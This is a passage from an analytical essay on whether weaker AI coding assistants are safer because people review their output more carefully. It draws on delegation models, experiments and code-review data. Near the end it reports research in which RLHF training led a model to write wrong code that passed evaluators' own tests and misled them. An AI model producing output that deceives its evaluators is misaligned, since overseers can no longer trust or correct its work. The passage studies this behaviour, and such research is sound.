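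An improvement in the AI can cause a larger drop in the success rate. For example, a worker who is poor at checking, with an ability of 0.1, gets a payoff of 3.25 from working by hand, after 1.25 is deducted for the work. Unchecked delegation to the 65% AI yields 3.10, so the worker keeps working by hand. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, unchecked delegation yields 3.80. The worker then delegates everything and checks nothing, because checking would lower the payoff. The success rate falls from 75%, the worker's rate by hand, to 70%.

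In the paper's example, the worker bears all of the effort, while the employer bears most of the loss from a failure. This mismatch causes the problem even though nobody overestimates the AI or acts out of habit. The employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears only 30% of the worker's costs. Its payoff drops from about 7.1 to 6.2 when the AI improves, and recovers only when the AI's success rate reaches about 74%. If the employer and worker had the same stakes, a better AI could not reduce the value of the work to either of them.

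The harm arises when a worker who would have done a task well by hand lets the AI do it less well. With the functions used in this example, a worker who would delegate to either of two AIs always succeeds more often with the stronger one, although they may check its work less. The result therefore supports choosing a weaker model for developers who would then write the code themselves, provided that they write it better than the stronger model does. It offers little support for choosing a weaker model for someone who will delegate to whichever model is available.

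The switches are sharp partly because of the simplification. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the amount delegated, some workers delegate only part of their tasks and the transitions become smoother. Paying workers for visible checking reduces the range of cases in which quality falls.

They also fit the equations to records of one clinician reading chest X-rays, where success meant matching expert labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with an AI, which succeeded in 36.8% by itself. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. The equations describe this pattern, but there were only 38 cases, so the clinician's two success rates differ by two cases.

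### Overestimating a better assistant

Time saved on one task is available for another. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, build this into a model in which a worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker reviews and corrects the result. The chance that a project succeeds is

1 − e^(−α*s* − *t*)

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The AI's scale is *s*, α measures how well scale translates into success on this kind of task, and *t* is the time spent on review. The AI fails with probability e^(−α*s*), and the review then fails to correct the result with probability e^(−*t*). Multiplying the two gives the chance that the project fails.

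Each project also takes a fixed setup time *t*₀. A worker with total time *C* chooses *t* to maximise the number of successful projects:

(1 − e^(−α*s* − *t*)) × *C* / (*t* + *t*₀)

Longer review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The best review time *t* satisfies *t* + *t*₀ + 1 = e^(α*s* + *t*), unless the AI is so good that the worker should not review at all.

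Qi and Wang assume that workers know the AI's scale but may misjudge α. Suppose that setup time and total time are both 1, and that the worker believes α to be three times its true value. Solving the equation for several levels of AI capability gives these results:

| α*s* | AI's success rate alone | Review time per project | Projects that fail | Successful projects | Successful projects with accurate beliefs |
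|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.15 | 32% | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.69 | 45% | 0.323 | 0.334 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 0.18 | 68% | 0.267 | 0.351 |
| 0.231 | 21% | 0 | 79% | 0.206 | 0.357 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0 | 61% | 0.393 | 0.424 |

A slightly useful AI raises output a little. As the AI improves further, the worker cuts review time too fast, and output falls well below what the worker would produce without AI. At α*s* = 0.231, the worker stops reviewing, believing that the AI succeeds half the time, although it succeeds in only about a fifth of projects. Beyond that point, the worker has no review time left to cut, so every improvement in the AI raises output. Output returns to the no-AI level at α*s* ≈ 0.38, where the AI alone succeeds in about 32% of projects.

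With these settings, output falls below the level without AI only if the worker believes α is more than about 1.8 times its true value. This happens while the AI is still weak. A careless user of an AI that succeeds in most projects does better than someone with no AI, so the paradox is more relevant to tasks at the limit of an assistant's ability than to routine code. People who underestimate the AI never lose from an improvement, but they gain less than they could. In this model, a habitual sceptic does best with the strongest assistant available.

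If the worker's beliefs are accurate, the number of successful projects always rises as the AI improves. But a calculation from the same equations shows that the share of projects that fail also rises, from 32% without AI to 50% when α*s* reaches about 0.69. The worker stops reviewing each project sooner because, with a better AI, an hour taken from review can produce more successes elsewhere. Past 0.69 the worker does no review, and further improvements in the AI reduce the share of failures.

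Over that range, successful projects increase by 57%, from 0.318 to 0.5 per unit of time, while failed projects more than triple, from 0.15 to 0.5. Qi and Wang give a failed project a value of zero, so a failure only wastes time. In software, a failed project may be a faulty payment system that other people use. If the harm to users from each failure equalled the value of a success, the net benefit would fall from 0.17 to zero, even though the worker had judged the AI correctly and maximised output.

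Most of the paper's remedies don't change the AI's capability. A firm can tell workers how often the AI fails on their tasks, which helps most when they overestimate a moderately capable AI. It can also charge workers part of the cost of using the AI, which gives them a reason to attempt fewer projects and review each one longer. Some firms do the reverse and reward employees for using more AI. Qi and Wang expect misjudgements to last because performance varies so much between tasks and new systems arrive before people learn the limits of the old ones.

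### When lost checking outweighs accuracy

The models differ in how effort turns into detection, and this difference strongly affects whether lost checking outweighs the gain in accuracy, which is the second premise. The comparison here assumes that a developer makes a fixed number of changes, knows the assistant's error rate and bears the full loss from every undetected error. That loss is set so that the developer catches 80% of errors when the assistant errs in 20% of changes, as in the earlier illustration. As the assistant improves, the developer chooses how much to check.

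| Assistant's error rate | Undetected errors per 100 changes: detection curve from Yin and colleagues | Curve from Qi and Wang | Curve from Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 6 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2% | 1.8 | 2 | 1.3 |

In the illustration from Yin and colleagues, each additional percentage point of detection takes more effort than the last, and a developer who puts in enough effort finds every error. An assistant that errs half as often then leads to more undetected errors than the less accurate one. One that errs a quarter as often only breaks even, because the developer catches 20% of its errors, the break-even detection rate found earlier.

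With the curve from Qi and Wang, every hour of review removes the same share of the remaining errors. As the assistant becomes more accurate, undetected errors stay constant until checking is no longer worth the time, and then they fall. With the curve from Huang and colleagues, each hour removes a smaller share than the hour before. The developer still catches 60% of errors when the error rate is 5%, and a more accurate assistant is always safer.

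So a rational decline in checking does not by itself establish the second premise. The stronger model is less safe only for some detection curves and some differences in accuracy, or if the developer overestimates its accuracy or uses it to produce much more code. The first column also suggests that a small gain in accuracy could be riskier than a large one.

In all three columns, the developer is better off with the more accurate assistant if saved checking effort counts as a benefit. With the first curve, the total of checking effort and expected losses falls from 0.48 to 0.18 when the error rate drops from 20% to 5%, even though the same number of errors get through. Users who share the losses but not the saved effort gain nothing from that change.

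### Habit and skill

These calculations assume that people check only when the benefit outweighs the effort. Many developers have other reasons to check. For example, antirez reads Redis code line by line, presumably regardless of the model's error rate. Wharton warns that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but its summary gives no supporting measurements.

Even a modest habit of checking can reverse the result. In the illustration from Yin and colleagues, suppose that a quarter of the developer's 80% detection rate comes from habit and the rest from self-interest. When the error rate falls from 20% to 5%, the habitual part stays at 20 percentage points and the rest falls from 60 to 15. The developer now catches only 35% of errors, but 3.25 errors per 100 changes get through instead of 4, so the frontier model is safer.

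People also aren't entirely free to choose how much they check. A team can require a second reviewer or a minimum set of tests, and those rules still apply when the model improves. But a reviewer can approve a change in two seconds, and an employer who can't see the reviewer's effort can't easily tell how carefully they checked. Deadlines can also reduce checking. Huang and colleagues find that a time limit can rule out both manual work and careful checking, which pushes workers towards unchecked delegation even if they would prefer something else.

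The equations also hold a person's ability to check constant. *The Institutional Window* (2026) draws on a model in which people learn from an AI's failures and lose skill the rest of the time. If they learn at rate φ, lose skill at rate γ and the AI fails in a share π of cases, the share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill is

γ / (φπ + γ)

With equal rates of learning and loss, this share is 83% when the AI fails in one case in five and 95% when it fails in one in twenty. A more reliable AI provides fewer failures to learn from, so people need more deliberate practice. The effect disappears only if checking a correct output teaches as much as diagnosing a failure. If this is right, reviewers' detection rate may fall even if their effort stays constant.

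### Shared mistakes and weak assistants

Qi and Wang assume that the worker's chance of correcting a project is independent of the AI's, which is doubtful when both rely on the same information. A reviewer who works from the same mistaken ticket as the model may approve the wrong code, just as tests based on the model's own misreading will pass.

There is evidence of this problem in medicine. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* reports on a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. On average, radiologists who had an AI tool did about as well as those who didn't, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of the radiologists. Those who had the tool gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also overlooked that they and the AI were often looking at the same evidence, and so counted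 it twice.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of double-counting as AI improves. In its model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity from a set of clues. An estimate's precision is how closely it tends to match the truth. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person combines the two estimates as if they were independent, which counts the shared clues twice and makes the person too confident when the estimates agree.

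If less than half of the AI's information overlaps with the person's, even a weak AI improves the person's estimates. With more overlap, a weak AI makes them worse, because it adds little new information and a lot of false confirmation. In the paper's example, λ is 0.67 and the person's precision is 1. An AI with a precision below 0.68 harms the person's estimates. Between 0.68 and about 1.10, the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. Above that, the AI does best alone, because the person's double-counting makes its estimate less accurate. In the same example, once λ exceeds 0.75, the pair never does best, however capable the AI is.

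Full automation eventually does better only because people keep failing to allow correctly for the overlap. Someone who did allow for it correctly would always improve on the AI's estimate, however good it was, so training people to do this would keep them useful for longer. The result also concerns average error in estimating a number, so it doesn't cover rare, irreversible failures such as a botched database migration.

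This is almost the opposite of the argument for an unreliable AI. In the model by Athey and colleagues, a weaker assistant can be better because people still have a reason to make an effort. Here effort plays no part, and a weak assistant that repeats what the person already knows does harm until it becomes more capable.

Moehring sees a role for a somewhat weaker AI. According to Wharton, an AI trained on information the person doesn't have can produce a better team than the most accurate AI, because the two share less information that the person might count twice. Moving down a tier doesn't give developers this benefit, because a smaller model reads the same ticket and files as a larger one. It will probably share the larger model's misunderstandings and add errors of its own. A developer who wants an independent check would do better to give the reviewer, or a second model, information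 the first model didn't have, such as the original customer request.

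## Whether people check stronger assistants less

Equations can predict that people will check a more accurate assistant less, but researchers have to observe people to learn how much less, or whether professional habit prevents it. A direct test would randomly assign people assistants of different quality and measure how they check the results. Dell'Acqua ran such a test with recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. For programmers, the evidence comes mainly from usage records, code review data and a laboratory experiment with planted defects, none of which shows how closely people check a stronger model compared with a weaker one.

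### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform and gave each of them 44 applications for a software engineering job. The recruiters had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested participants' mathematical ability, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

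A quarter of the recruiters worked without AI. The others were randomly assigned an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or practically always, and the instructions told them how accurate it was. Recruiters received feedback on the first 12 applications, eight of which came with AI advice. The results cover the remaining 32. Dell'Acqua left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

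The experiment tested a simple model. The AI gives a recruiter a signal about each candidate, and the recruiter can either act on it or put in effort to find out the truth. A more precise AI leaves less doubt, so the recruiter acts on its signal alone more often, including sometimes when it is wrong. Suppose half the candidates are suitable and the effort of finding out the truth offsets a tenth of the value of a correct decision. Under the model, a recruiter with a 75% accurate AI relies on the signal alone for 20% of candidates and gets 1.0% of all decisions wrong. With an 85% accurate AI, the figures rise to 51% and 1.6%. With a 95% accurate AI, the recruiter relies on the signal alone for 84% of candidates, but the error rate falls to just under 1%.

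The table gives the main results. Each figure is the average for recruiters without AI plus the group's estimated difference from that average. The 10-point scale also reflects how confident the recruiters were in their decisions.

| AI's accuracy | AI advice followed | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Correct decisions | Accuracy on a 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 | 8.1 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
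| About 75% | 53% | 30.2 | 8.7 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| About 85% | 74% | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 18.8 | 8.1 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is the best direct evidence that people check a more accurate assistant less. The two groups did not clearly differ in how often they clicked to open sections of an application, so recruiters with the weaker AI seem to have looked at about the same information for longer.

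However, recruiters without AI spent only 20 seconds. Compared with that, the 85% AI barely reduced the time, and the 75% AI increased it by half. Recruiters with the 75% AI may have used some of the extra time to reconcile their own judgement with advice they knew was wrong in one case out of four. Time did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, since recruiters with the almost perfect AI took as long as those with the 85% AI.

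The extra time made little difference to the decisions. People using the weaker AI were right one percentage point more often, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Judging by that p-value, the true difference could be anything from about four points in favour of the weaker AI to about two in favour of the stronger one. On the 10-point scale, people using the weaker AI did better by 0.2 points, at the edge of statistical significance.

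Dell'Acqua attributes most of the weaker AI's benefit to experienced recruiters. Those who reported considerable hiring experience gained 3.1 percentage points from the 75% AI, compared with 0.4 for the rest. This agrees with the theoretical result that an unreliable AI helps experts most, but the two estimates' margins of error overlap heavily.

### Objections to the experiment

Collins points out that the 85% AI would have done much better without the recruiters. They would have scored 85% if they had accepted every recommendation unread, but they scored 74% because they replaced correct recommendations with wrong decisions more often than they corrected the AI's mistakes. Recruiters with the almost perfect AI overruled it in about 15% of cases and were nearly always wrong to do so, although their instructions said it was right more than 99% of the time.

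This complicates the second premise of the argument for weaker models, that the loss of checking outweighs the gain in accuracy. The stronger AI's ten-point advantage did vanish from the final decisions, but inattention alone can't explain that, because recruiters who accepted every AI answer without checking would have preserved the advantage. Without help, the recruiters were right in only 72% of cases, whereas in Dell'Acqua's model anyone who makes the effort finds the right answer. Developers are in a better position because they can run the code, and reading a correct change too carefully may waste time but will seldom make the change worse.

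Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy caused the difference in behaviour, since the instructions were also worded differently. Recruiters with the 85% AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while those with the 75% AI read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that people barely react to the difference between 75% and 85% and that the adjectives may have mattered more. Researchers could test this by describing the 85% AI in the more cautious words. If recruiters then stayed attentive, a firm could use the more accurate AI and keep recruiters attentive by changing its description. Collins expects that a repeat of the experiment would not find the difference in recruiters' accuracy, but thinks it would be more likely to find the difference in time.

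A much larger experiment with language models found a similar gap between what the model could do and what its users delivered. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to none, and had experienced professionals grade their work. Access to a model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people needed by about 8%. Models trained with more computing power did steadily better work on their own, but the quality of the work people did with them stayed about the same.

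Merali's explanation is that people stop once the work is good enough and take the rest of the benefit as saved time. The pay may have encouraged this, because a grade of 5 earned the same full bonus as a 7. Merali's main results are about time and quality rather than checking, so they can't show whether people overlooked a strong model's errors or discarded some of its better ideas. They do show that an employer who buys a stronger model may get faster work but not better work.

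### Automation complacency

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people supervising a machine without the practice they need when it fails. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described complacency, in which people monitor automation too little, and automation bias, in which they follow its advice without seeking other evidence. Both affected experts as well as novices. *The Institutional Window* cites a 2023 result in which the share of correct ratings by inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when AI suggestions misled them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. If this applies to code, a reviewer could catch a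 smaller share of an accurate model's errors while trying just as hard, because those errors are rarer.

### How much freedom programmers give an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people let Claude Code act without approval more often as they gain experience. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

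Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners have little reason to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention. But someone might interrupt often and still accept the finished code unread. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Auto-approval doesn't prove that people check less, because clicking an approval prompt is weak evidence that they read anything, and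 some may have turned the prompts off because they were tiresome.

The longest turns are the best evidence on whether better models lead people to supervise less. Between October 2025 and January 2026, turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, even though Anthropic released a new top model, Opus 4.5, during that period. If people gave the agent more freedom only because the model was more capable, turn length should have jumped after the release and then levelled off. Steady growth suggests a more gradual cause, such as growing trust, more ambitious tasks or improvements in the surrounding software.

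If trust grows mainly with use, a developer who switches to a weaker model may also come to supervise it loosely after some months, so the switch would only delay the problem.

The smooth curve doesn't rule out capability as a cause. People adopt a new model at different times and may take weeks to find out what it can do, so a sudden improvement could have a gradual effect. The measure also describes only one turn in a thousand. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled within weeks. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People may have relaxed as the model improved, or the better model may have needed less correction.

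People may also hand over work just because their partner is a machine. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, had 2,234 people create advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Teams with an agent made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17% more of the work. Ju and Aral suggest that delegating to an AI is socially easier because people don't worry about overburdening it or owing it a favour. That would be as true of a weaker model as of a stronger one.

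People who hand over more work don't necessarily supervise it badly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using Claude to rate how well each user understood the task. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Yet sessions with users rated intermediate or higher succeeded 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices, counting only successes backed by hard evidence such as passing tests or committed code. When a session ran into trouble, experts still met that standard in 15% of cases and novices in 4%.

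These users may be able to delegate more because they know what to ask for and what to verify. The comparison is partly circular, though, because the expertise rating depended partly on what users asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected it. A session could also count as successful if the code passed its tests but had a fault the tests didn't cover.

### Code review when output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its developers to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them.

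The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

By a rough calculation from these shares, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The company's total pull requests roughly tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by only half, so the developers seem to have run short of time rather than lost interest. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments.

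The company's records show no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence that a team can greatly reduce human review per change without an obvious rise in faults. The automated reviewers and better models may have helped.

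Reverts are a crude measure. He and colleagues warn that they miss many defects, as well as incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A bug that lets a password reset link work twice, for example, would not cause a revert until somebody discovered it. The number of reverts can also grow while the share of changes reverted stays stable. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, the estimated number of reverts per developer was about 40% higher, although the number of pull requests rose faster. More changes went through with a similar rate of visible faults, and the rate of hidden faults is unknown.

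The study also can't show whether developers reviewed a stronger model's work less carefully. The company's logs don't record which model each person used, and reviews became less thorough as the number of changes grew, whichever model had written them.

Broader data suggest that reviewers are paying less attention to all kinds of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked human comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI use and to 46% for those without. Because the decline was nearly as steep for code without traces, trust in AI can explain only part of it, although some of that code may also have come from AI.

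Studies of how people review AI-written code partly conflict. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites two of them. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-written pull requests received no review. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with code written by people. Both findings can be true if reviewers skip many AI-written changes and spend longer on the ones they examine.

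### Missing defects while checking

Even someone who checks an AI's work may not find its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted an AI's work without evaluating it. One said they examined a system's output at first, then handed the work over once it was going well. Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. People often checked less on purpose, because a task was unimportant or time was short, but one admitted that when busy they sometimes didn't notice they were doing it.

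People's memories of their own inattention are unreliable, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent whose output the researchers controlled. The agent's code was correct for a third of the tasks and failed the supplied tests for another third. For the rest, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

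Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required tests, but many of their extra checks could not have exposed the defect, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent wrote a billing function that ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge revealed nothing, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown a balance other than the correct value of zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

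Participants were also overconfident. After missing a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These rates are rough because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no clear effect.

These results show that detecting defects depends on what people test as well as how much effort they make. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent longer on the task, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8. After participants saw their results halfway through, they made extra checks no more often than before, but they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Dissanayake and colleagues found that more of the participants' checks led them to recognise a defect. A developer who reads a weaker model's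 code for longer may therefore gain little without knowing which assumptions to question.

The experiment also gives limited evidence on whether visible failures keep people alert. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the researchers treat it as suggestive. Across all the silent defects, participants did about equally well before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%).

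Suppose, generously, that each visible failure raises the detection rate on the next task from 39% to 50%. A model that failed visibly on one task in five would raise its user's average detection rate by only about two percentage points. In the earlier break-even example, the smaller model was safer only if a developer who caught 80% of its errors caught less than 20% of the frontier model's. Brief extra alertness after each failure would produce a far smaller gap than that. A model that failed constantly might have a larger effect, but it would be of little use.

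### Whether weak models keep people alert

Early coding models made frequent mistakes. If errors alone keep people alert, users of those models should have been especially careful. In 2022 Neil Perry and colleagues tested this indirectly by comparing programmers with an assistant based on an early OpenAI coding model to programmers without one. According to *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, people with the assistant produced more security vulnerabilities but rated their code as more secure.

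That model was very weak by 2026 standards, but its weakness did not prevent overconfidence. Security faults often have no visible effect, so users may have learned little from the mistakes they noticed about the ones they missed. The experiment compared an assistant with no assistant, so it does not show whether a stronger model would have made the same programmers even more overconfident or given them fewer vulnerabilities to miss.

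People can also rely on an AI in cases where it is usually wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong. Help based on the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions it got right, but made no clear difference on those it got wrong. People who were directly shown the model's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

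Dell'Acqua's recruiters, by contrast, spent more time when they had the 75% AI and often rejected its advice. One possible reason is that their instructions told them how often it was wrong, whereas Perry's programmers had to find out for themselves. If so, whether users know how weak a model is on their task matters more than how weak it is. A developer who deliberately chooses a weaker model knows that it makes more mistakes, which may partly explain the careful habits that Lyton and Ford report. A colleague whose employer gives them the same model without telling them this might not develop those habits.

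The closest trial with programmers is *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which gave 243 people, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to solve short programming tasks with either no AI or one of seven models. The researchers assigned the models at random, but added the group with GPT-4o, the strongest model, later. People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, while those with the weakest model, CodeLlama-7b, took 10 seconds more. No model clearly increased the number of tasks people completed.

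The trial also recorded how often people accepted the suggestions that appeared as they typed. They accepted 9% of suggestions from the weakest model, 5% from a larger version of it and 15% from GPT-3.5, so acceptance did not rise steadily with capability. Users of the larger version complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code. Accepted suggestions from the two stronger autocomplete models were more likely to remain unchanged a minute later. This suggests that programmers corrected or removed more of what they took from the weakest model, which fits the argument for weaker models. However, a suggestion may also survive because it is right, and Mozannar and colleagues did not measure how carefully people read the code or how many of the model's errors they missed.

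No published trial appears to have randomly assigned developers to a stronger or a weaker model and measured how well they check its code. METR's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 used random assignment but measured progress on a task. A suitable trial could plant the same silent defects in both models' output, so that any difference in detection would come from the developers' behaviour and not from the kind of mistake. It would have to run for months, because people's supervision of Claude Code keeps changing over hundreds of sessions. The researchers would also have to describe both models in the same words, because different descriptions could affect how carefully developers check, as they may have done with the recruiters.

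## How easily each model's coding mistakes are caught

The third premise of the argument for weaker models is that their mistakes are easier to see than those of stronger models. This is separate from how often a model makes mistakes. Because some mistakes are easier to see than others, two developers can review code with equal care and catch different shares of the mistakes in it.

### Kinds of mistake

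Some mistakes, such as passing two values to a function that accepts one, stop the program with an error message that names the line. A coding agent usually fixes these before the developer sees them, because it runs the program itself.

Other code runs and passes its tests but doesn't meet the specification. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and the model writes `if total > 50`. Tests with orders of £30 and £80 pass, but a customer who spends exactly £50 pays for delivery. The developer has to compare the code with the written rule, or think to test an order of exactly £50, to find the fault.

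Insecure code often does everything that the specification asks. A model might look up a customer by adding whatever someone types into a web form to a database query:

`"SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

This works for a name like Smith, but someone who types a quotation mark followed by database commands can change what the query does, and may be able to read every customer's record. Ordinary use rarely exposes the problem, so a reviewer has to know the pattern and look for it, or run a scanner that checks for it.

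Models also sometimes invent the names of packages, which are bundles of published code that a program can download and use. If no package has that name, the installation fails and the mistake is obvious. If an attacker has published malicious code under the name, the installation succeeds. Whether anyone notices the mistake therefore depends on what the attacker has done, not on which model made up the name. Restricting installations to a list of approved packages prevents the problem with any model.

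A model reviewing code can also report a fault that isn't there. Dismissing the report takes the developer time but doesn't harm the software, while an unnecessary repair may introduce a real fault.

### A higher detection rate without fewer hidden mistakes

A weaker model's mistakes can be easier to spot on average, even if each kind of mistake is equally easy to spot in both models' code. In the hypothetical example below, each model makes 100 changes. The developer finds every mistake that stops the program or fails a test, and 39% of silent defects, the same rate as participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

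| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that stop the program or fail a test | 12 | 1 |
| Silent defects | 8 | 4 |
| Mistakes caught | 15.1 | 2.6 |
| Detection rate | 76% | 51% |
| Undetected errors | 4.9 | 2.4 |

This developer would catch a larger share of the weaker model's mistakes, but twice as many would still get through, because the easy mistakes raise the detection rate without making the silent defects easier to find. With a coding agent, even the higher detection rate may disappear. The agent will have repaired most of the 12 obvious mistakes before the developer sees the code, leaving eight silent defects to find instead of the stronger model's four.

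A high detection rate is therefore not enough to support the third premise. Either a stronger model's silent defects must be harder to recognise, or the stronger model must produce silent defects where a weaker one would have failed openly. Researchers have found examples of both.

### Training that makes wrong code convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how easy it was to spot mistakes in programs from two versions of the same model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce output that people rate highly. Because human ratings are expensive, companies usually train with an automatic substitute. Wen and colleagues designed one for programs after a pilot in which evaluators mostly wrote two or three simple tests. It rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.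 To count as correct, a program had to pass all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

Ten computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it and write their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a correct judgement. The training barely changed how often the programs were right, but the students' approval rate was 14 percentage points higher for programs written after it. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students approved 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after.

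The students spent slightly longer on programs from the later version (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but their detection rate fell from about 70% to 52%. A model's mistakes can therefore become harder to catch even when people check just as carefully.

Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of the student's tests. The model now divided its code into fewer functions and used more complicated loops and conditions. Students who couldn't follow the logic relied on tests, which the model had become good at passing. It also made fewer of the mistakes students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one example, the program written after training passed 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the one written before, but it passed every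 test the students wrote.

At these detection rates, the model whose mistakes are harder to spot would have to make 38% fewer of them for the same number to go undetected. That is a large disadvantage, but a big improvement in accuracy would outweigh it. If the earlier version made mistakes in 20% of changes and its successor in 5%, about 5.9 errors per 100 changes would go undetected with the earlier version and 2.4 with its successor.

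The experiment is good evidence that training can make a model's mistakes harder to catch, but it compared two versions of the same small size and about equal accuracy, not a strong model with a weak one. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. How easily a model's mistakes are caught therefore depends on what its developer rewarded, and a cheaper model from the same company may have gone through similar training. The sample was also small, at ten students. Nine of them made more errors with the later version, and the average increase was only just statistically significant.

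*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) found that larger, more refined models were right more often, according to OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense*. But when they did not answer accurately, they were more likely to give a wrong answer than to avoid the question.

A model can give more correct answers than its predecessor and also more wrong ones, because it declines fewer questions. Suppose an early model answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly, declines 40 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor answers 60 correctly, declines 5 and gets 35 wrong. The successor is more useful, but its users have more wrong answers to find. Wrong answers are also harder to notice than refusals, because somebody has to check the answers to catch them.

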